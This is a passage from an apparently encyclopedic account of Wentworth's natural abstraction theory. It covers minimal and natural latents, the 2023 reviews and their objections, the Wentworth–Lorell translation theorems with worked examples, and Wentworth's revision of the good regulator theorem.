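Wentworth acknowledged in the same essay that a definition with so few instances "probably" wasn't right yet. He also objected that full independence requires the latent for "tree" to explain everything two oaks have in common, even though facts about oaks do not seem to belong in the general concept of a tree. The latent must include even a fact that only two trees share and that has no bearing on any other tree.

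He therefore proposed a weaker condition for systems with infinitely many observables. For a small number ε, any finite group of observables must share less than ε of mutual information with the rest of the system, conditional on the latent, apart from a finite number of exceptions. A minimal latent is one that satisfies this condition and whose information is contained in every other latent that does.

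Now an agent can use all the observables outside any finite group, however large, as its latent. The minimal latent can therefore contain only information that remains when any such group is removed. Suppose there are infinitely many pairs of variables, and each pair records a private coin flip that resampling preserves. The minimal latent then contains none of the flips under the weaker condition, whereas it contains all of them under the original one.

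The weaker condition handles oaks less well. In an infinite forest with infinitely many oaks, each oak has something in common with infinitely many others, so facts about oaks would stay in the latent. They would drop out only if there were finitely many oaks. In a finite system, every other observable can count as an exception, so any latent satisfies the condition, even one with no information, and the minimal latent is always empty.

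One reader suggested adjusting ε to get a hierarchy. An agent could first sort trees into groups small enough for a single latent to explain nearly everything their members share, which might recover the species. Repeating the process on those latents might recover the genera, and so on up to "tree". But the reader also pointed out that an agent could start by sorting trees by backyard, and summaries of backyards can't be combined into genera. Wentworth's definition takes the observables as given, so it doesn't determine which grouping an agent should start from.

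The weaker condition also left open whether a minimal latent exists. Wentworth argued that one exists if each variable interacts directly with only a limited number of neighbours. Information would have to travel a long way to affect infinitely many variables, and by the Telephone Theorem only highly redundant information can travel that far. Given all the highly redundant information, each variable should then share more than ε information with only finitely many others. But this last step assumes that distant variables become independent given whatever resampling preserves, and Wentworth had only sketched a proof of that.

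Based on this argument, he claimed that his three definitions (information that travels far, information that survives resampling, and minimal latents) pick out the same summaries in infinite systems with local interactions. He expected the last two to agree even without locality, but had no proof or sketch of one, and invited someone else to find a proof. He described the agreement between such different-looking definitions as one of his main pieces of mathematical evidence that he was on the right track.

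That evidence was weaker than it looked. The step from minimality to redundancy is sound, and so is the criterion for existence in the finite case. But the full equivalence also requires that highly redundant information be enough to make distant variables independent, and that claim still lacked a full proof. Even a complete proof would only have shown that the three definitions describe the same information.

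### Finitely many windows

Two reviews of Wentworth's work appeared in 2023. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote the longer one, *Natural Abstractions*, after discussing their draft with him. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, published a rougher one. He based it on long conversations in 2022, including one during a journey of about 36 hours, when he questioned Wentworth about the mathematics.

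Soares had once hoped for a similar theory. Even a superintelligence would need something equivalent to the concept of energy to predict the distant future of a box of gas without simulating every particle. He hoped that "tree" and "window" were messier concepts of the same kind.

Soares's main objection was that Wentworth's theorem about resampling applied only to infinitely many variables. This restriction matters because large finite systems don't always behave almost like infinite ones. Soares constructed an example in which they don't, and Wentworth agreed that the mutual information in the infinite system need not be the limit of its values in finite ones. In the example of the stick that many people measure, resampling eventually erases the information about its length unless there are infinitely many measurements. The world contains only finitely many windows, so Soares couldn't see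 what anyone could learn about windows from the theorem.

In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth had written that he expected his results to predict reality accurately in practice, even if the proofs contained errors. Soares answered this kind of defence by saying that physicists often use equations that work for finite approximations and ignore mathematicians' complaints about infinity. Wentworth, he argued, had a result about infinity that was not useful for any finite case.

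Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected to the reliance on infinite limits, and Wentworth accepted the point from both reviews. He told the three reviewers that finite approximations had been a major focus of his for the past couple of months and had proved harder than he expected. Later work answered this objection more directly than any other. Wentworth and Lorell proved theorems that apply to as few as two observables and allow for errors.

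Soares also worried that the definition was circular. If the concept of a window is whatever one could infer about a window from all the other windows, one must already know which things are windows. He wasn't sure this was fatal, and it probably isn't, because clustering algorithms face the same problem and get around it by iterating. They guess some groups, work out what the members of each group have in common, use that to improve the groups, and repeat. Wentworth had this kind of clustering in mind, but his theorems about minimal latents assume it has already been done.

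### Which variables, and at what cost

Chan, Lang and Jenner's most serious objection to the definition itself was that its result depends on how one divides a system into variables. In their example, two particles are either both on the positive side of a line or both on the negative side. Suppose, for instance, that a fair coin places a centre at +1 or −1, and that each particle's position differs from that centre by an independent, normally distributed error of about 0.1. One can then tell the side from either particle's position, with a chance of error below one in 10²², and the two positions are independent given the side. The side is therefore a minimal latent, to an excellent approximation.

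A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. These two numbers contain the same information as the two positions, but they are independent of each other, so the minimal latent is empty.

Wentworth answered that the physical world strongly favours some divisions over others, because things interact locally. An evolving creature's senses do not mix together the states of five distant patches of space. Each patch can still be described in different ways, but this is harmless because redescribing a single variable doesn't change the information it contains. A physicist who commented on the review supported him, pointing out that researchers who try to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction have a similar problem with the choice of variables, and that several of them also rely on locality in space to solve it.

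The reviewers were not convinced. Centre of mass and separation are reasonable variables for a physicist to use, and they aren't local. A long series of overlapping local changes can also add up to one that mixes distant variables. Locality seems to rule out most of the strange alternatives, but it can't supply a unique list of observables if sensible people use more than one. The later theory doesn't settle the matter either, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on how to divide the world into observables. They usually picture the observables as separated in space or time, although their mathematics doesn't require it.

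Another objection concerned what it means for one latent to contain another. Suppose that one agent stores a concept X and a second stores f(X), where f is a cryptographic scrambling rule that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. X and f(X) carry the same information, so each contains the other by Wentworth's definition, yet the second agent could not in practice work out what the first one meant. This matters because the hypothesis is interesting largely for suggesting that people could recognise their own concepts inside an AI system, which requires a translation that is feasible in practice as well as possible in principle.

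Wentworth agreed entirely and said that the representation of abstractions had been his main topic for the past month. His 2025 paper with Lorell asks when one agent can guarantee that its latents are a function of another agent's, but it still leaves aside how hard that translation is to compute. A commenter on the review argued that if all minds are supposed to acquire the same abstractions, the theory should say how much data and computation that takes, a question that doesn't arise for an agent that already knows the true distribution.

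### Small latents and small summaries

Soares also examined Wentworth's extension of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, a classical result in statistics. In this theorem, X is a large set of observations, and a parameter Θ plays the role of the latent. If a summary G(X) contains far fewer numbers than X but keeps all the information in X about Θ, so that P(Θ | X) = P(Θ | G(X)), then the distribution of X given Θ must belong to an exponential family, apart from a small number of exceptional variables. The normal distribution belongs to such a family, and the sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares are enough to summarize them, however many measurements there are.

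Wentworth hoped to use this theorem to show that natural abstractions lead to simple distributions. Soares objected that the theorem assumes convenient estimates are available, when the hard part is explaining why they so often are. For example, when someone estimates a gear's speed from a small patch of metal, Θ is the speed and G is the estimate.

Wentworth first answered that it was enough for Θ to be small. Soares disagreed, and a standard example from statistics shows why. The Cauchy distribution looks like a normal distribution but produces far more extreme values. When measurements follow a Cauchy distribution around an unknown centre, they are independent given the centre, which is a single number. But no summary of fixed size preserves all the information the measurements contain about the centre, so preserving it requires keeping every measurement.

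Wentworth conceded that this was a big gap in his theorems and that he had kept confusing Θ with G. A minimal latent could thus be very small and part of every agent's model, yet still require an enormous memory to infer perfectly from observations. He had also hoped to connect the theorem to resampling, but he told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof was wrong and put an 80% chance on the claim itself being false.

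### Proofs, experiments and expectations

Chan, Lang and Jenner noted that the claims about redundancy and minimal latents had only rudimentary proof sketches. They recommended proving that minimal latents exist in some reasonably large and realistic class of systems, to make sure the theory wasn't empty. They also thought Wentworth relied too much on other people to tidy up his work. The Telephone Theorem had been public for about a year and a half before they wrote out the first full proof.

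Wentworth defended his informality, arguing that researchers should add precision only once they know which precise version is right, and that academics spend too much effort making their work defensible at the expense of finding things out. He conceded that he had been overexcited when he called abstractability "basically proven". He had assumed from physics that deterministic constraints would be low-dimensional, which he now thought was arguably false in general. One of the reviewers replied that greater precision would have helped him reach true results faster. Wentworth had announced at least one proof that turned out to be wrong, which supports the reviewer's point.

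The reviewers were also worried that almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, nobody had carried out a major experiment. They sketched one themselves, using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each:

1. Train a model to estimate the probability of any image X.
2. Train a function Λ(X), starting with one that returns the whole image and is therefore trivially a mediator.
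3. Reduce the information in Λ(X) as far as possible, with a penalty whenever a pixel depends on the other pixels given Λ(X).
4. See whether what remains resembles a human concept.

The digit alone would not be enough, because half of a handwritten six also shows some of the writer's style, which helps predict the other half. The optimistic prediction was that Λ would contain the digit, the style and very little else. The reviewers also proposed testing the supposed equivalence with resampling by redrawing the images pixel by pixel and checking whether the same information survived.

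They saw serious problems with the plan. It requires 784 separate penalties, and the model of the images might assign high probabilities to pictures that look nothing like digits. They also warned that the function with the least information might not be minimal, because another mediator could contain more information in total and still lack some of what Λ contains. Wyner's measure and Wentworth's definition differ in this way even in systems as simple as the noisy copy.

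Wentworth liked the proposal and said he had run some fairly simple checks on MNIST networks the previous summer, using information at a distance instead of minimal latents. He was in less of a hurry to run major tests. He thought he already had a good deal of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, and that for the details he was still unsure about, it was hardest to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing. That is a fair reason to interpret experiments on minimal latents carefully, but a less convincing one to postpone testing whether different systems learn similar concepts. The reviewers pointed out that people who study the insides of neural networks were already making progress on that question without the theory.

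Soares came to doubt convergence itself. He suspected that any definition loose enough to include windows would also include a great many other natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would strongly influence which of them it paid attention to. The mathematics of minimal latents doesn't count against this, because the definition applies to agents that already model the same observables, and two agents with different goals might not choose to model the same ones.

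## Natural latents and translation between agents (2023 to 2025)

Showing that a latent is minimal in the 2022 sense requires comparing it with every other mediator, and there are infinitely many. In December 2023 Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell proposed two conditions that involve only the latent and the observables. The latent must be a mediator, and it must be recoverable from any single observable (strong redundancy). A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. Its advantage over other latents is no longer part of the definition and has to be proved.

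Natural latents and minimal latents are the same, apart from irrelevant noise, when there are two observables, but they can differ when there are three or more. For example, two coin flips and a record of whether they match have a minimal latent that no single observable determines, so they have no natural latent. For larger systems, Wentworth and Lorell at first required only weak redundancy, as in the 2022 theory, but switched to strong redundancy because it gave much better error bounds.

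### Measuring how natural a latent is

For two observables, the mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information the observables still share given the latent. The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), the uncertainty about the latent that remains after observing only one of them. Both errors are zero for an exact natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell use a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container as a standard example. Any one chunk of reasonable size is enough to estimate the gas's temperature very precisely. Given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk give almost no information about those in a distant chunk. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent over distant chunks of the gas.

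The same test applies to the two villages and to the game of telephone, in which players copy one bit perfectly and flip the other with probability 0.01.

| Latent | Observables | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather front | The two villages | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| Weather in the east | The two villages | 0 | 0.68 bits |
| Copied bit | Original message and message 10 | 0.559 bits | 0 |
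| Copied bit | Original message and message 100 | 0.013 bits | 0 |

If the players flip the noisy bit only one time in a million, it almost always survives 100 steps, although it doesn't count under the Telephone Theorem because it is eventually lost. The whole original message is then a natural latent between itself and message 100, with an error of about 0.0015 bits. Over ten million steps, only the copied bit would be a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell call this timescale separation, where over some period one part of a system's state almost certainly stays the same while the rest becomes effectively random. Natural latents can therefore include information that lasts a long time but not forever, which fixes a serious weakness of the 2021 theory.

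### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and anyone can work out R from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. The essay *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (July 2024) compares Λ to a pipe that is the only connection between the two observables. Since R is present at both ends, it must have gone through the pipe, so anyone who knows Λ can work out R.

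For two observables, a proof that allows for errors takes three steps:

1. Someone who knows Λ has uncertainty H(R | Λ) about R. Learning X₁ as well would reduce it by I(R; X₁ | Λ) and leave H(R | Λ, X₁). What is left can't exceed H(R | X₁), because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average.
2. The reduction I(R; X₁ | Λ) can't exceed what R and X₂ together reveal about X₁, which is I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(R; X₁ | Λ, X₂). The last term is at most H(R | X₂), because nobody can learn more from R than they were uncertain about.
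3. Adding these limits together gives H(R | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

If all three terms on the right are zero, Λ determines R exactly. If the mediation error of Λ is ε_med and the redundancy error of R is ε_red, the remaining uncertainty about R given Λ is at most ε_med + 2ε_red. Wentworth and Lorell prove the same bound with Bayes nets. They show that attaching a copy of R to any variable in a net adds at most the uncertainty about R given that variable to the net's error, and then attach one copy to each observable.

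The bound also resolves a difficulty with the 2022 definition, which is that two latents may belong to different agents and have no joint distribution. Each term on its right-hand side comes from a single agent's model, so the bound holds for every joint distribution that agrees with both models.

Three results about natural latents follow:

- A natural latent is minimal among mediators. It is redundant, so any other mediator determines it.
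- A natural latent is maximal among redundant variables. It is a mediator, so it determines anything else that each observable determines.
- A natural latent is unique up to relabelling. If two latents are both natural, each determines the other.

In the gas, a complete record of the molecules between two chunks is also a mediator, and it determines the temperature. A variable that records only whether the gas is hotter than 50 °C is redundant, and the temperature determines it. Another agent's natural latent might be the temperature in Fahrenheit, which is the same information in different units. When the conditions hold only approximately, "determines" means "leaves little uncertainty about", and the bound limits how much uncertainty remains.

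The theorem of December 2023 covered a looser kind of latent, which Wentworth and Lorell now call stochastic. Each observable had to contain all the information about the latent that the observables contain jointly, but the latent could include random noise. This noise can link two latents in a way that neither agent's model shows. For example, let A, B₁, B₂ and C be independent fair bits, with X₁ = (A, B₁) and X₂ = (A, B₂). Bob's latent is (A, C), and Alice's records whether C matches B₁. Alice's latent by itself contains no information about the observables, so it passes the redundancy test trivially. But someone who knows Bob's latent can learn B₁ from Alice's, so Bob's mediator does not contain everything in hers. Wentworth and Lorell excluded such cases by redrawing one latent from its distribution given the observables, which breaks any link between the two agents' noise.

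The problem disappears if each observable must determine the latent's value, since the latent then has no noise of its own. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains that this assumption makes the proofs much shorter and improves the bounds. In a draft from March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell could guarantee only that Bob's latent determines the probabilities of Alice's. By September they had rewritten the paper around deterministic natural latents, for which Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's. It is a separate and much harder question whether every stochastic natural latent has a deterministic counterpart with similar errors.

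### Two thousand coin flips

The paper illustrates the bound with an example in which Carol has a coin of unknown bias. She initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and computes the median, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Because each flip counts as 0 or 1, the median shows only which side came up more often.

The observables are the two batches of flips. The coin's bias is a mediator with no error, since the flips are independent given the bias. The redundant variable is the median of the first batch, which is not a natural latent because it's a poor mediator. Someone who knew only that most flips in the first batch were heads could still learn roughly 2.9 bits about one batch from the other.

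The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch predicts that median well unless the coin is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error as follows:

1. Under Carol's uniform prior, the number of heads in the second batch is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 1,000.
2. For each of these numbers, work out the probability of every possible number of heads in the first batch, and hence the probability that its median is heads.
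3. Find the entropy of the median in each case, and average the results.

The answer is 0.058 bits, which a rough estimate confirms. A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously in doubt only if the bias lies in a band about 0.06 wide around one half. Carol gives that band a probability of 0.06 and has up to 1 bit of uncertainty within it, so her overall uncertainty is roughly 0.06 bits.

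With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. This bound counts the redundancy error twice, although that error is zero for the first batch. Using a separate error term for each observable lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The paper leaves this version as an exercise. The actual error is lower still, about 0.041 bits, because knowing the exact bias gives more information about the median than estimating the bias from 1,000 flips.

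### Why larger observables work better

Treating every flip as a separate observable would have worked poorly for Carol, because one flip is a weak predictor of another. Under her prior, two flips match with probability 2/3, so someone who has seen one flip still has 0.92 bits of uncertainty about another. Someone who has seen the median of one batch of 100 flips has about 0.18 bits of uncertainty about the median of another batch, and for batches of 1,000 the uncertainty is 0.058 bits.

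Wentworth and Lorell use three coin flips as an example of a system with no natural latent. A latent that any one flip determines can contain at most 1 bit, so it would have to be equivalent to that flip. But the other two flips don't determine that flip, and they are not independent of each other given it.

Grouping observables can't make mediation worse. For example, if all the coin flips are independent given the bias, so are any non-overlapping batches of flips. The theorem needs only two observables, so a large system can be divided into two or three chunks without losing anything the proof requires. Doing so also avoids the error terms that accumulate with the number of observables in Wentworth and Lorell's bounds for larger systems.

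They also calculated the errors for 24 noisy measurements of one number. The number came from a standard normal distribution, and each measurement added independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The number mediates perfectly between the measurements, but all 24 together contain 2.14 bits of information about it that a single measurement lacks. This is redundancy error in the stochastic sense, since no measurement fixes the number exactly. Grouping the measurements would reduce the error to 0.78 bits with three groups of eight, or 0.49 bits with two groups of twelve.

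It would not fall much further with more measurements, because the two halves together hold twice as much data as either one, and doubling the data always improves the estimate of a continuous quantity by about half a bit. The same is true of a coin's bias. Wentworth and Lorell's essays call the bias of a die or coin a natural latent "to reasonable precision", and the choice of precision matters.

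If Carol recorded only which tenth of the scale from 0 to 1 contained the bias, each batch would leave about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the record, but the batches would still share about 1 bit given the record. If she recorded the bias to the nearest hundredth, mediation would be almost perfect, but the redundancy error would rise to about 2.3 bits. These errors are not small, since her two batches share only about 3.9 bits. Such errors matter much less for the temperature of a gas, because half a litre of air determines the temperature to roughly one part in 10¹¹, which gives more than 35 bits to someone who starts with only a rough idea of it.

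### When one agent can guarantee a translation

The paper of September 2025 applies these results to two agents, Alice and Bob, who may have completely different latents. It makes three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observables X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about anything else.
- They divide this part of the world into the same two observables.
- Each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ in that agent's own model.

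Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. By the translation theorem, she can be sure of this if and only if her latent is natural. Since her latent is already a mediator, this means that each observable must determine it.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is minimal, so it is a function of every other mediator, including Bob's. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself, so each observable must determine her latent, as in the earlier proof that a minimal latent is redundant. When mediation and redundancy hold only approximately, Alice's latent still has low entropy given Bob's.

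Alice and Bob from the weather example satisfy all three assumptions, but neither has a natural latent, so neither is guaranteed a translation. The theorem also requires Alice's latent to be a mediator. A reader of the paper noted that she could otherwise use a constant, which is trivially a function of any latent Bob has but useless to both of them.

The guarantee covers translation in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain many details that Alice's lacks, such as the position of every molecule between two chunks of gas. Each agent can translate the other's latent only if both latents are natural.

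When only the translation from Bob to Alice matters, it is enough that Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant. Another reader suggested applying this to a person and an AI system that agree in advance about some future observables. The system could gather information about them, and the person could in principle read the redundant variable they cared about from the system's latent without seeing the observables. The reader added that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't reliably reveal, and these would not be redundant.

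### What the translation theorem leaves out

The theorem establishes that a translation exists but doesn't show how to find it. If Alice had complete access to Bob's model, she could set his latent to its current value, have his model generate an example of X₁, and work out her own latent from that example. In the exact case, every possible example would give her the same answer. But she would also need to know which signals in Bob's brain or network make up his latent, and which two parts of the world it mediates between. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the agents to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

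The assumption of equal probabilities is restrictive. In a discussion of the paper, one of its authors acknowledged that the theorems aren't always robust when the agents' predictions agree only approximately, and mentioned another version of the theory that partly avoids the problem. The reader who raised the point argued that a much more capable AI system would usually predict somewhat better than people, and that we would want to know it still had something corresponding to human concepts wherever its advantage was small.

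Scientific theories raise the same difficulty. The paper suggests that scientists could use natural latents to find concepts that will survive a change of theory. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory's latents explain every interaction between them, then the old theory's natural latents are functions of the new theory's. The paper mentions Newtonian gravity, which general relativity reproduces in the appropriate limit. But the two theories' predictions agree only approximately, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover this case.

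The theorem also doesn't imply that agents will use natural latents, though Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect that they will. A system that must pass information through a narrow channel to predict one observable from another should tend to keep the smallest mediator. A system that needs its conclusions to be reliable even when some inputs fail should tend to track redundant variables. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the argument from limited capacity doesn't explain every case. For example, the general properties of dogs include a consensus genome of about 1.2 gigabytes, which nobody remembers and hardly anyone has seen. People still think of individual dogs as varying independently around some set of shared properties, and Wentworth and Lorell regard the reason for this as an open question.

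### Deriving a latent by redrawing the observables

In all these examples, someone proposes a latent, such as temperature, and then tests it. For two noiseless observables with finitely many values, one can instead derive the latent from a table. The table has the values of X₁ down the side and those of X₂ along the top, with a mark in each cell whose combination has positive probability. Marked cells in the same row or column belong to the same block, and blocks merge until no two share a row or column. The block's label is then the largest variable that each observable determines on its own. As in the 2022 theory, an exact natural latent exists only when the observables are independent within every block, and the label is then that latent.

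Noise usually merges the whole table into one block, which makes this method useless. Wentworth and Lorell's alternative is to redraw the observables:

1. Start with a value for each of the observables X₁, …, Xₙ.
2. For each observable, draw a new value from its distribution given the original values of all the others.
3. Use the complete list of new values, X′, as the candidate latent.
4. Calculate the mediation and redundancy errors of X′.

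Suppose the observables are three batches of 500 rolls of the same biased die. To redraw the first batch, one samples a bias that fits the 1,000 rolls in the other two, then simulates 500 rolls with that bias. One redraws the other two batches the same way, sampling a new bias each time. The new batches reflect the die's bias about as well as the old ones, but the individual rolls are different. If a natural latent exists, redrawing replaces the noise in each observable and approximately preserves the latent.

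Unlike Wentworth's procedure of 2022, this one redraws each observable only once, so there is no limit to define.

Two theorems support the method. The mediation error of X′ is never larger than its redundancy error, so checking redundancy is enough. If some latent over at least three observables has errors ε_med and ε_red, the redundancy error of X′ is at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red. X′ may not be the best latent, but this bound limits how much worse it can be.

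A poor result is therefore also informative. For the 24 noisy measurements, taken separately, X′ had a mediation error of 0.001 bits but a redundancy error of 2.13 bits, so no latent over those measurements can have both errors below about 0.13 bits. Someone who got this result would know to group the measurements before trying again.

These theorems use the stochastic kind of redundancy, since X′ contains fresh noise. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* says that its shorter proofs require giving up this construction. The method also requires the distribution of each observable given all the others. This is easy to calculate for normal distributions, which Wentworth and Lorell used in their test, but much harder for data such as photographs.

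### Who chooses the observables

Like minimal latents, natural latents depend on the choice of observables. Wentworth and Lorell's example of a wooden chair has two natural latents. If the observables are the chair's parts at one moment, the latent is the chair's position and orientation, which anyone who knows its shape can work out from any part. If the observables are the whole chair at different moments, the latent is its shape. A person can sensibly use both concepts, but two people who want to translate between their concepts must divide the chair into observables in the same way.

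Exactly how a system is divided into parts often hardly matters. The Ising model, a standard toy model of a magnet, is a grid of tiny magnets that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. When this tendency is weak, distant regions are independent, so there is no shared information for a latent to capture. When it is strong, most of the magnets point the same way, and this shared direction is a natural latent over distant regions. Many choices of regions give the same latent, provided each region is large enough to reveal the direction and the regions are far enough apart to have little direct effect on each other. Individual neighbouring magnets meet neither condition.

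Dogs are less straightforward because a single dog may have three legs, so it doesn't reveal that dogs usually have four. Wentworth and Lorell therefore use random groups of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs as the observables, and the latent consists of the statistical properties that every such group reveals. For the separate question of whether a particular animal is a dog, the observables are the animal's features, such as its face, fur, bark and genome, and several different selections of features give the same answer. In a discussion of how to define clusters, they grant that the theory has to handle the choice of features somehow, and they expect the best clusters to be those that hardly depend on it.

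That answer works less well at the level of physics. A reader pointed out that one atom in a dog is equally compatible with a cat or an elephant, so "dog" is not strongly redundant over atoms. One author agreed and said that weak redundancy didn't fit either, because an observer could lose far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. A better condition might be that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms are enough to identify it. But the obvious way to formalise this fails, because information can be encoded so that it can be recovered from any 2% of the variables even though any single variable carries no information about it. Such codes require variables with enormous entropy, so limiting the size of each variable might make the condition work.

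A small change to the observables can create or destroy a natural latent. Another reader imagined three boxes of doughnuts. All three have the same proportion of large doughnuts, but only the first two have the same proportion of vanilla ones. If both proportions vary from day to day, a mediator must include the vanilla proportion to explain why the first two boxes resemble each other. The third box doesn't reveal that proportion, so there is no natural latent over the three boxes. A commenter suggested separating size from flavour, which would give a natural latent for size, but warned that someone who could split variables at will might find an "abstraction" shared by car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms and philosophy papers, because almost everything in the world is slightly correlated with everything else.

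In a simpler version, two agents divide the same facts differently. Suppose there are two boxes. All the doughnuts in both are the same size, large or small with equal probability, and the same flavour, vanilla or chocolate with equal probability. Alice treats each box as an observable, so her natural latent consists of the size and the flavour, which is 2 bits. Bob's first observable is the sizes in both boxes, and his second is the flavours in both boxes. Bob agrees with Alice on the probability of every possible arrangement of doughnuts, but his two observables are independent, so a latent with no information is enough to mediate between them. Alice's latent can't be worked out from Bob's.

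The translation theorem doesn't apply here because Bob's latent doesn't have to mediate between Alice's observables. It would apply if he also wanted to predict one box from the other and adopted a latent that fully explained the connection between them. Whether he does may depend on what he wants the doughnuts for.

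## Agents with different preferences (2020 to 2026)

Two agents that care about completely different details can still depend on the same summary, because an agent can use only the information its evidence contains, and evidence from far away contains much less than the agent might want. If evidence were not limited in this way, agents with limited attention might each track only what matters to their own goals, and their variables would have little reason to match.

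### Why distant evidence matters only through the summary

Let X be the detailed state of the part of the world an agent cares about, and let Y be evidence from far away in space or time. Suppose that X and Y are independent given some summary T, so that P(X | T, Y) = P(X | T). The agent chooses an action a, and its utility u(X, a) can depend on the details of X in any way at all. Given the evidence, the expected utility of an action is

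E[u(X, a) | Y] = Σₓ P(x | Y) u(x, a)

= Σₜ P(t | Y) Σₓ P(x | t) u(x, a)

= Σₜ P(t | Y) U(t, a),

where U(t, a) is the average utility of the action when T = t. The evidence now appears only in P(T | Y). Preferences determine U, and so they determine how the agent uses T, but they can't change what Y reveals. If two pieces of evidence give the same probabilities for T, they call for the same action, whatever the agent wants.

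Suppose a sealed box of nitrogen is at either 300 K or 600 K, and yesterday's measurements give a probability q that it is at 600 K. Alice wants one particular molecule to be moving faster than 1,000 metres per second at noon today. Bob doesn't care about that molecule, but wants a different one to be moving slower than 200 metres per second. The standard distribution of molecular speeds gives the probability of each outcome at each temperature.

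| | At 300 K | At 600 K | Given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's molecule is fast enough | 0.011 | 0.132 | 0.011 + 0.121q |
| Bob's molecule is slow enough | 0.070 | 0.026 | 0.070 − 0.044q |

Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay 5 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if their own molecule does what they want. Alice should buy when q is above about a third, and Bob should buy when q is at most a little under a half. Yesterday's evidence might even be a list of every molecule's position and velocity to ten decimal places. Collisions have since made those details useless, so the list is no more useful to Alice than a perfect thermometer, even though it includes her molecule.

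The conclusion also holds approximately when X and Y still share a small amount of information given T. If they share ε bits and utilities range from 0 to 1, an agent that uses only P(T | Y) loses at most √(2ε ln 2) in utility on average. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the distance between two distributions by a function of their KL divergence. When ε is 0.001, the average loss is less than 0.04.

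The derivation shows that T is enough for these agents, but an agent may need less. Dana wants a third molecule to be in the left half of the box at noon. The chance is one half at either temperature, so she has no reason to represent temperature. If the ticket always costs 5 cents, even Alice only needs to remember whether q is above a third.

An agent that can observe X more closely may need more than the temperature. If an instrument measured Alice's molecule a trillionth of a second before noon, the molecule would usually not collide again before noon, so she could learn far more from the reading than from the temperature. Bob would need a separate reading of his own molecule, so they would no longer rely on the same variable.

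Agents can also share a variable and still want different things. If Alice and Bob could both reach the heater, she would turn it up and he would turn it down.

### Agents that learn their goals late

Alice needs to remember more if she doesn't yet know the price of her ticket. If it could be any price between 1.1 and 13.2 cents, she has to remember q itself, because for any two values of q, some price in that range makes the ticket worth buying at one value and not at the other. Bob would also have to remember q if his ticket could have any price between 2.6 and 7.0 cents.

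Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) generalises this idea. The cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the original theorem in 1970, claiming that a regulator can work well only if it is a model of what it controls. A regulator is anything that controls something else, such as a thermostat, and they called it optimal if it made the outcome as predictable as possible. They proved only that an optimal regulator with no unnecessary randomness chooses its output as a function of the system's state. By that standard, a regulator that copies its input can count as a model. Their proof also assumed that the regulator observes the state directly.

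Wentworth first replaced predictability with expected utility and gave the regulator only indirect evidence. If two observations lead to the same posterior (the probabilities of the system's states given the evidence), they pose the same decision problem, so the regulator has no reason to treat them differently. Its output can then be written as a function of the posterior. But this result describes only the regulator's behaviour, so a lookup table from thermometer readings to actions could satisfy it without calculating any probabilities. Wentworth told AXRP about a similar difficulty in biology. Biologists talk about the bacterium *E. coli* as if it kept an internal model of its surroundings and made decisions, but the models they write down are simple dynamical systems.

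To reach a conclusion about what is inside the regulator, Wentworth gave it a memory. It receives evidence Y, stores something about it, and loses access to Y. Only then does it learn which game it is playing, meaning which actions are good in which states of X. It must choose using its memory and this later information. Wentworth assumes that the regulator plays optimally, that it stores as little information as possible, and that the possible games are varied enough to separate any two posteriors. In outline, the proof is:

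1. If two pieces of evidence give the same posterior over X, the best strategy is the same after either one, so storing different memories would waste space.
2. If they give different posteriors, at least one game has different best actions after each. The regulator can act differently only if it has stored different memories.
3. The memory is therefore the same exactly when the posterior is the same, which makes it a relabelled copy of the posterior.

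Together with the derivation above, this gives a condition under which agents must represent T. If X and Y are independent given T, the probabilities of T determine the posterior over X. If X also determines T, as the velocities of all the molecules determine the temperature, the posterior over X determines the probabilities of T. When both conditions hold, the memory contains exactly the probabilities of T, whatever the regulator's preferences. These conditions are closely related to mediation and redundancy.

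The theorem does not prove that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models, although one reader took it to show this. A trained network does not play perfectly, and it may have plenty of spare memory. The theorem also does not specify the encoding, so a regulator could store the posterior in a form nobody could recognise.

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks with no obvious model inside them. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that when an agent can perform a regulation task, even without an obvious model, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment. Their result is much more general than Wentworth's, but it places no comparable requirement on the agent's memory, because the observer supplies the interpretation.

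### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

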